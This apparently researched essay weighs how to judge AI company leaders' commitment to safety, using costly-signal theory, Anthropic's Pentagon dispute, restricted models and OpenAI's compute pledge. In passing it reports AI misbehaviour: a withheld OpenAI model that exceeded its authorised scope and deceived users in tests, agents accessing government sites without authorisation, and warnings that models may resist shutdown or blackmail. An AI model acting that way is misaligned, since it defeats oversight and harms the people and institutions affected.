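# Measuring AI company leaders' commitment to safety, and why small differences matter under catastrophic risk

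## What commitment to safety means in an AI company

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and a small number of people at those companies decide how fast to build them and what precautions to take. Commitment to safety is a leader's or company's lasting willingness to give up money, speed or influence to reduce risk. Outsiders try to measure it because of an argument about expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one possible outcome is bad enough, a leader who makes it even slightly less likely does a great deal of good on average. This is an example of tail risk, the risk from rare outcomes so severe that they can dominate the average loss.

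Engineers, investors and regulators have practical reasons to know which leaders are committed to safety. Engineers choose where to work and when to leave. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly quit in September 2026 over the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* calls the biggest initial offering in history. Regulators have to decide how much to leave to the companies, and the US federal government currently leaves them nearly everything. Its main instrument is a voluntary pact of 308 words. In Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the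 pact "no substitute for hard law". Some company leaders dislike this arrangement too. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that no one had elected him and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making these decisions.

Most people who rank AI leaders go by impression. In January 2026 the writer Robert Wright asked, in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, whether he would most trust Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with the planet's future. He picked Hassabis, and acknowledged relying on one week's evidence. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer had asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause in building bigger models if every other company were willing, and he had replied "I think so." Wright conceded that this is easy to say, since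 nobody expects every competitor to be willing, and that Amodei had said roughly the same thing at Davos. He preferred Hassabis to Amodei because of their longer records. Hassabis has long wanted international cooperation on AI, while Amodei wants democracies to use AI to gain a durable military lead over authoritarian states. Wright thought Amodei sincere but misguided. He doubted that Altman had much of an ideology, and recalled that Altman had called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, about two years before OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT. Wright therefore placed both men on a single ranking although he faulted them for different things, Amodei for his judgement and Altman for his inconsistency.

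Impressions also depend on who is asked. CNBC and Generation Lab polled 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* reports that 31% trusted Altman to act responsibly on AI, 29% trusted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 24% trusted Amodei. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), published by a consultancy, reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in which Amodei ranked first of the three with a net rating of -33, followed by Altman at -51 and Zuckerberg at -66. The pollsters asked different populations different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither is much help to someone choosing an employer. Young Americans trusted Anthropic's chief executive less than Zuckerberg, even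 though the expert reviewers behind Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company.

### Frontier developers, catastrophic risk and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of humanity losing control of its future.

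California's 2025 statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses numerical thresholds so that courts can apply it. A company counts as a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. An accident could easily exceed these thresholds and still fall far short of mass death.

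A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Companies call it a "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" or "frontier safety framework", among other names. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of these documents. A typical framework describes how the company looks for risks, what levels of dangerous capability should trigger action, which precautions go with each level and who makes the decisions.

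### Motive, judgement, authority and persistence

People who ask whether a leader is committed to safety usually want to know four things: whether the leader cares about the risk (motive), estimates it well and decides sensibly how much of it to accept (judgement), can act on that decision (authority), and will still act on it despite financial pressure or opposition from rivals or colleagues (persistence). Strictly, commitment means motive plus persistence. But a leader who is ready to make sacrifices does little good if they misread the danger or cannot stop a launch, so anyone interested in outcomes has to ask about all four. A leader can easily have some of these qualities and lack others, as a few invented executives will show.

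Anna has only the motive. She lies awake worrying about a catastrophe and gives a third of her salary to safety research. But she assumes the next model will be harmless because the last one was, her parent company sets the launch dates, and she stopped raising objections after two colleagues mocked them in the spring.

Ben has good judgement about risk. He estimates a 3% chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and outside experts who later test the model reach about the same estimate. The risk does not trouble him, because he expects to have sold his shares before any harm occurs. He could not block the release even if he wanted to, and when a rival launches early, he stops asking for estimates.

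Carla founded her company and holds most of the votes, so she has the authority to cancel any launch with one email. But she regards safety as a branch of marketing, has never finished reading a risk assessment, and drops her staff's precautions as soon as investors complain.

Finally, Dev requires every model to pass a test for offensive language before it leaves his division, and he has kept this rule through a funding crisis and a lawsuit. He is persistent, but he keeps the rule because he hates to back down in public. The test has no bearing on catastrophic risk, and the parent company releases its strongest models through a different division.

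Each of them would look good on some measure. Anna would impress an interviewer, Ben would impress a forecaster, Carla looks strong on an organisation chart, and Dev has always kept his word.

Management researchers met the same difficulty when they studied trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier work on why people trust one another and settled on three grounds: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (holding to principles which that person finds acceptable). They argued that each may vary independently of the others. In their example, a mentor may be honest but know too little to help, or be kind but damage a career through lack of ability. Ability corresponds roughly to judgement, benevolence to motive and part of integrity to persistence, but the scheme has no separate place for authority. They also proposed that integrity matters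 most early in a relationship, before the person who trusts has had much chance to see any benevolence. Nearly everyone who judges an AI leader remains at that stage.

There is a little evidence from other industries on how these parts relate. Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues (2014), in *Skills, knowledge and senior managers' demonstrations of safety commitment*, interviewed 60 senior managers at 11 air traffic organisations. They counted the ways of showing commitment to safety that each manager described, and separately scored the manager's knowledge of air safety. Knowledge had no significant association with the count, but managers who drew on more sources of information to understand a problem also described more ways of showing commitment (a rank correlation of 0.35). At least among these managers, factual expertise and the outward signs of commitment don't necessarily go together, but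 judgement in a broader sense seems to have some connection with those signs.

Leaders also commit to safety for different reasons. *What does safety commitment mean to leaders?* (Fruhen, Griffin and Andrei, 2019) distinguishes affective commitment (the leader wants safety), normative commitment (the leader feels an obligation) and calculative commitment (the leader weighs the consequences of neglecting safety). Across 40 interviews and 89 survey responses, only affective commitment was consistently associated with visible safety behaviour. In a survey of 1,503 workers in the resources industry, reported in *Leaders as motivators and meaning makers* (Fruhen, Andrei and Griffin, 2022), those who saw their leader's commitment as calculative reported less compliance with safety rules. These are correlations in self-reported data from other kinds of work, and they apply only loosely to AI companies.

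Calculative commitment, however, has a weakness that is easy to imagine in AI. A leader who takes precautions because accidents are expensive has no reason to continue once falling behind a rival looks more expensive. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that companies have an incentive to rush products out before a competitor does "even if they have the best intentions".

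### The leader and the organisation

An organisation's commitment to safety consists of its rules, budgets, staff habits and the people with the power to say no. Either the organisation or its leader can be committed without the other.

A chief executive can be committed to safety even if her company isn't, for example if she would willingly delay a model for a year but her board would replace her for trying. Several AI leaders have less personal control than their fame suggests. The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* points out that Altman runs OpenAI only as long as his board lets him, that Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic and that Hassabis is not the most senior employee at his company. One reader of Wright's essay in Nonzero raised the same objection to his choice of Hassabis as winner, saying that anyone who trusts Hassabis with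 the future must also trust DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, and its executives. The reader added that culture below the executive level matters too, because executives have limited influence once a company passes a certain size.

If a chief executive indifferent to safety took over a company where a release committee could veto launches and half the engineers would resign if anyone dissolved it, the precautions would continue, at least for a while, without the chief executive's support. The law can also require precautions regardless of the leader's attitude. The California statute requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. The penalties are small, though. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per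 violation and note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, so one maximum fine would be 0.005% of its annual revenue.

The frameworks often leave the decision to whoever is in charge. Most of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues read use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. This makes it hard to tell from the document alone whether the company has a commitment to safety that doesn't depend on its current leader.

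### Proxies, reliability and validity

Nobody can directly observe a readiness to make sacrifices. It shows only when safety conflicts with something else the company wants, and much of the response takes place in private meetings. Outsiders therefore have to use proxies, which are observable things that stand in for it. *Modeling the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* reports that researchers on industrial safety generally measure management commitment either by asking managers or by monitoring what they do. Fruhen and colleagues suggest that employees use proxies too, inferring a manager's commitment from working conditions such as the equipment, staffing and training they get.

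A proxy's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than noise. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure.

A diner might judge the hygiene of a restaurant's kitchen by how clean the tables look. This measure is reliable, because ten diners on ten evenings would mostly agree about which restaurants have clean tables. But it is not very valid, because a restaurant with clean tables can still have spoiled chicken in the fridge. An inspector who swabs one random spot in the kitchen is testing for the right thing, but the result is unreliable because it depends so heavily on the spot. The same kitchen could pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

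The definition of reliability can be put as a formula. If real differences between restaurants contribute variance V_real to a score, and noise contributes V_noise, then

reliability = V_real / (V_real + V_noise).

With a real variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. The real variance comes from differences in whatever the score measures. The diner's score measures tables, so high reliability does not show that it also measures kitchen hygiene. Low reliability does limit validity, because a score's correlation with its target cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A swab test with a reliability of 0.25 could correlate with kitchen hygiene at 0.5 at most.

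In the air traffic study, the reliability of the commitment score is much better established than its validity. Two coders counted the ways of showing commitment that each manager described, and their agreement was 0.80, so roughly four-fifths of the variation in the counts reflected the managers' answers rather than disagreement between the coders. But the count may not measure commitment, because a manager who can describe ten ways of showing it may practise only two. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their own scores for safety frameworks. Scoring involves subjective judgement, which threatens reliability, and a documented commitment may not reflect what the company does, which threatens validity.

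One remedy, proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is to grant independent auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, so that they could give even strong sceptics "justified confidence" in a company's safety claims. Without such access, outsiders can use five kinds of evidence.

Leaders' statements and actions are evidence of their commitment to safety. The most informative are costly signals, which require sacrifices that an uncommitted leader wouldn't make. Another source of evidence is how companies allocate money, staff and research compute, the computing power they use for research and development rather than for serving customers. Companies also make promises, the most demanding of which is the pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing models if the models reach stated danger levels without adequate safeguards. Outside groups publish scorecards that grade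 several companies on the same safety indicators. Staff testimony can come from individuals, like the OpenAI colleagues whose memos about Altman feature in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Researchers can also survey staff to measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how highly their managers prioritize safety.

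## What leaders' statements and costly actions reveal

Nearly every head of a frontier developer says that safety matters, so hearing one of them say it should change few minds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little it should change them. Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted to safety. Suppose also that 95% of committed leaders would give a certain speech about the dangers of AI, and that 85% of uncommitted leaders would give it too, because it pleases regulators and recruits. (These percentages are illustrative, like the others in this example. Nobody has measured them.) After the speech, the observer should put the probability of commitment at

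P(committed | speech) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose the leader cancels a profitable product over a safety concern, which 60% of committed leaders and 20% of uncommitted ones would do. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75 that the leader is committed. The cancellation is much better evidence than the speech, even though fewer committed leaders would do it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is about 1.12 for the speech and 3 for the cancellation.

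Repeating a speech adds little evidence, because a leader who gives it once will give it ten times, whatever the motive. If each speech were independent evidence, ten would count as much as one cancellation, since the speech's likelihood ratio raised to the tenth power is about 3. Refusing to give the speech is more informative than giving it. Only 5% of committed leaders would refuse, against 15% of uncommitted ones, so a refusal lowers the probability that a leader is committed from 50% to 25%.

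A sacrifice can also bring rewards. If cancelling the product wins admiring coverage and new customers, more leaders of both kinds will do it. If 70% of committed leaders and 40% of uncommitted leaders would cancel, the probability that a leader who cancels is committed falls from 75% to 64%. Anyone judging a sacrifice therefore needs to know the net loss and who else would have made the same choice.

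### Four ways to make a signal costly

Political scientists study this problem because governments in a crisis have every reason to bluff. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted signals by when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on the sender keeping their word. This gives four mechanisms:

- **Tied hands.** The sender pays later, and only for backing down. A chief executive who announces that outside experts will test every model before release has tied her hands, because journalists will notice if she skips a test.
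- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays now and never gets the money back. A company that builds an expensive laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities has sunk that money whether or not it listens to the results.
- **Installment costs.** The sender pays later, whatever happens. A company might sign a ten-year contract to pay for resident auditors.
- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays now but recovers some of the cost by following through. If a company invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret, the safety checks it has promised become cheaper to carry out.

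CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this scheme to AI in a 2023 report, and one of its three case studies covered how companies send signals through language model releases. CSET cautioned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that the openness a signal needs can conflict with security and privacy. It defined a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down or failing to deliver. This definition is too narrow for judging company leaders, because a company that quietly withholds a product also loses something, without having promised anything.

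To find out which signals people believe, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and one level of cost: 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had already paid and could not recover the money. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

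| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Under three of the mechanisms, a small cost did not raise credibility. Average ratings fell slightly, though not by statistically significant amounts. One explanation, which Quek takes from earlier work, is that a small payment suggests the sender can't bear a larger one. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. Quek concludes that every mechanism works when the cost is high, but for installment costs the high-cost rating did not differ significantly from the costless one (p = 0.147).

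The costless ratings in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45, even though a cost of zero is the same under any mechanism. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost under every mechanism except reducible costs, so the wording of the scenarios seems to have mattered a good deal.

These experiments also measure only what observers believe about a sender, not whether senders who sink costs really are more determined. Quek's earlier experiments, which the paper summarises, come closer to testing that. Quek randomly assigned some players high resolve, and those players were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did carry information. But receivers gave way equally often with or without the signal, so they apparently ignored useful evidence.

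In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that a country with aggressive plans might behave well until it had the technology, even at some sacrifice, because the technology would be worth far more than what it had given up. A sincere country might later change its mind or its leaders. They are writing about states, but both problems seem to apply to companies. A leader who gives up $200 million in 2026 has shown what they will do when $200 million is at stake. That is weak evidence about a later choice between a precaution and control of the world's most valuable technology, and by then someone else may be running the company.

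### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, insisted that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contracts had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop these exceptions. By then officials had threatened to remove Anthropic from their systems, label it a "supply chain risk" and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon applied the label.

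The direct loss was modest. The Pentagon's award was worth up to $200 million, according to Patell and Guest. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, so the award was at most about 4% of that year's sales. Amodei said the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it had taken a loss of this size before.

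The label could cost far more, because it restricts government contractors' use of Claude, Anthropic's model. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the label left the vast majority of them unaffected. Anthropic has since claimed billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The actual loss is uncertain, because Anthropic had reason to reassure customers in March and to emphasize the damage once it was suing.

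Whatever the amount, Anthropic is still bearing the cost. A California court struck down one version of the label in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, issued under a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors that rely on Claude run legal risks while that ruling stands. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case. These are installment costs in Quek's sense, and the fact that Anthropic has borne them for nine months is better evidence than a promise to bear them.

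Other companies made different choices. Common Dreams reported before the deadline that Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon and that Google was close to one. OpenAI then took over Anthropic's role. It said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics pointed to phrases such as "for all lawful purposes", according to Beebom's *Claude Hits #1 on App Store As 'Cancel ChatGPT' Trends*. If OpenAI did win the same limits, the episode is weaker evidence of a difference between the two companies than it appears.

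Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude was outside the top 100 iPhone apps in January but reached number one on 28 February, according to TechSpot's *Claude is the top free app on iPhone right now*. Free sign-ups had risen by more than 60% since January, though a Super Bowl advertisement probably helped. Beebom cites an estimate of 503,424 downloads on 28 February, a record for the company.

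The downloads that followed Amodei's refusal don't weaken it as evidence of his commitment to safety, because that evidence depends on what he expected when he refused. He knew about the threats but could not have counted on the downloads. The next executive who considers defying the Pentagon will know about both, so observers should read less into a similar refusal.

The refusal is better evidence of persistence than of concern about catastrophe. Mass surveillance mainly threatens civil liberties. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are too unreliable, and he allowed that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Some experts also thought he was trying to fix a problem he had helped create. Military Times' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former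 Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She gave Anthropic half the blame because it had hyped its models' abilities for years.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic's decision to offer its Mythos models only to organisations it selects bears more directly on catastrophic risk. The blogger eido-askayo (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June 2026, including power, water and healthcare providers. The restriction costs Anthropic whatever everyone else would have paid for Mythos, an amount nobody outside the company can calculate.

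But restriction has commercial advantages too. A model too dangerous to sell to the public is a good advertisement for the ones on sale, and Anthropic launched a public model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the same day in September as Mythos 5.1. Restriction also limits the company's legal exposure. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even an executive who cared only about money would therefore hesitate to release a model that strangers could use to hack hospitals.

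OpenAI made a similar choice. Also on 1 September, it announced that its Astra model had crossed the "Critical" line for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and that it would keep the model's most advanced abilities from the public. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes both announcements. By then, restricting a dangerous model did little to distinguish the two companies. Anthropic deserves more credit for doing so months earlier. In June it had predicted that many rivals might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. OpenAI announced its own restricted model three months later.

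On 28 September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI had planned an October launch and that the model showed "higher levels of deception" in tests. The company lost the launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. The blogger Reece (2026) noted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* that the price and quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had been drawing users away from OpenAI, and presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the news story to lower expectations for the conference.

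OpenAI kept much of its investment in GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling the release. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It would also have been a bad week for a launch. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and on the day of the cancellation it apologised to Australia for its handling of one such incident. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published a study the same day in which the existing GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessors. AI executives were due at the White House the next morning.

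Holding the model back also has a simpler commercial explanation. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so a leader with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back to avoid angering customers. The share of uncommitted leaders who would have done the same is therefore probably well above the 20% in the earlier example.

OpenAI's pause in training may be more informative than the cancelled release. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that a week earlier the company had stopped training its most advanced models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Customers had no access to those models, so OpenAI had less commercial reason to stop. How much the pause cost OpenAI depends on how long it lasted, and an earlier one was brief. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra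 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra, and the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### Offers to slow down if rivals do

In all these cases a company acted without waiting for its competitors. Leaders more often offer to hold back only if everyone else does, as Hassabis did at Davos when asked about a pause. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down and submit its models to external evaluation, and Altman and Musk had echoed the call for a slowdown.

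A conditional offer to slow down costs a company money only if the condition is met. If a leader sees a 2% chance that every rival will agree, and expects a slowdown to cost the company $10 billion, the expected cost of the offer is $200 million. If the offer also reassures regulators and attracts researchers, it could easily be profitable. A company that has fallen behind might even want its rivals to accept, since a slowdown would keep them from pulling further ahead.

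On this view, the offers are a form of evasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, finds support for it in Anthropic's share prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic will accept resident evaluators even if other companies don't, but will do the rest of what it calls "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry does. Meanwhile, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

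The offers may also be a sound response to competition. If one of five frontier companies stops, the other four carry on, and the one that stopped loses revenue, researchers and political influence that it could have used to make the others more careful. A leader who cared only about preventing a catastrophe might therefore refuse to stop alone and push hard for a joint slowdown. Unconditional promises have problems too, and companies have already withdrawn some of their pause pledges. The weakness of this defence is that all five companies can use it, since each can truthfully say that the other four would carry on.

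A sincere leader and an evasive one would use the same words, so observers have to look at what each does to bring the condition about and what each does without waiting for it. Anthropic's acceptance of resident evaluators counts in its favour. A September paper also does to some extent. In it, 22 experts urged policymakers to place auditors inside frontier AI companies and set "concrete safety requirements". PYMNTS lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them. Such rules would bind their own employers, which makes the request riskier than a general wish for everyone to slow down. The risk was still small in 2026, under a president who called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

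On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more detailed offer, which The Next Web covered in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A detailed offer is a little riskier to make than a vague one because a rival can accept it.

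Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards.

A company that wanted to escape the limits would raise objections like these, but so would one that wanted the limits to work, because a measure that is easy to game restrains only honest companies. Publishing the figures counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company that was only stalling could have objected without them. If Anthropic now proposes a better measure, or OpenAI keeps to its own limits without a deal, that would be much stronger evidence than anything either has written so far.

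### Risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

US law requires a company to publish a prospectus disclosing the risks to investors before it sells shares to the public. In its prospectus, made public in October 2026, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that models may resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The risk section is 93 pages long, compared with 38 in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

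The news site The State of AI argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus deserve more weight than the company's earlier ones. The site says that for five years Anthropic gave up little by talking about existential risk, and that doing so helped it stand out from competitors. In a prospectus, the company is legally liable for its claims and makes them to people who are deciding whether to invest.

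Liability discourages lying, but a company takes a much greater legal risk by omitting a danger than by exaggerating one. If Anthropic left out a danger that later came about, shareholders who lost money could sue. They could quote Amodei's own public estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. If Anthropic listed a danger that never came about, hardly anyone would have grounds to complain. A lawyer would therefore advise both committed and indifferent companies to list the danger. If 98% of committed leaders and 96% of uncommitted ones would follow that advice, the warning would raise the probability that a leader is committed from 50% to only about 50.5%. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

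The warnings would have been costly if they had frightened off buyers. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had "every reason to question that path". Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in November, and Adevărul reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. The founders also keep 50.1% of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, so unhappy shareholders can't do much about them.

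A promise in the prospectus to give up profits for safety would have been costlier, because it could have deterred some investors and given others grounds to sue if Anthropic broke it. Mowshowitz thought the company instead played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business, though most reporters found the warnings extreme. The prospectus also doesn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety.

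## Computing power, staff and money given to safety

Investors could have learned more from a figure for safety spending than from the long list of warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. Computing power, staff and money can be counted, so outsiders can follow them from year to year. Giving them to safety also takes them away from other work. A chip running a safety experiment can't be used to train the next product at the same time, and a leader who thought safety pointless would resent the waste.

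Compute gets most of the attention, partly because it is expensive. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on it in 2025, well above its revenue for the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Compute is also fairly easy to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chips and read usage logs but can't check an executive's concern for safety in the same way.

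### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It promised this compute to the problem rather than to the team, which it described as its main research bet, and it expected many others to contribute.

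OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever's and Leike's departures became public. About 25 people were still on it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune a few days later, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

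The sources said OpenAI allocated compute in quarterly budgets, and researchers who needed more before the next budget could ask for "flex" capacity. They said that managers routinely refused the team's requests, that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence inside the company. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

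In April 2026, The New Yorker reported in a long investigation of Altman that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 2% of the chips has well under 1% of the computing power.

OpenAI has said little in its own defence. It did not answer Kahn's requests for comment, but Altman and Brockman did reply to Leike's public criticism. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep growing with the stakes, and said they preferred rigorous testing of models under development to theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. That preference is a reason to use safety compute for testing instead, and the pledge's wording would have let OpenAI count it, but they gave no figure. In 2026, when The New Yorker asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, a company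 representative answered "That's not, like, a thing." The remark is damaging, but it was not a response to the compute figure.

### What "secured to date" does to the promise

If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, its promise committed 20 of them to safety. Once it had 1,000 units, it could keep that promise by giving safety 2% of its compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, it would have grown tenfold by about autumn 2025.

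The 1% to 2% figure could be a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 or of the larger amount it had when it disbanded the team in 2024. After ten months of growth at Epoch AI's rate, OpenAI would have had about 2.5 times as much computing power, so 2% of the 2024 amount would equal about 5% of the 2023 amount. On either reading, the team got at most about a quarter of the promised 20%.

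The words "over the next four years" give OpenAI more room for interpretation. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether they meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it disbanded the team, and it has until July 2027 to deliver the rest. That would be an odd plan, since a company saving most of the computing power for the fourth year would have little reason to break up its main team for the work in the first.

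The reporting is good evidence that the Superalignment team got far less computing power than readers of the announcement would have expected. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the pledge didn't make clear what would count as breaking it. A tied-hands signal works only if outsiders can tell when the sender has backed down. OpenAI got credit for a large number in 2023 without defining what the number meant, although the bad publicity since then suggests that the vagueness protected it less than it might have hoped.

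### Anthropic's 6%

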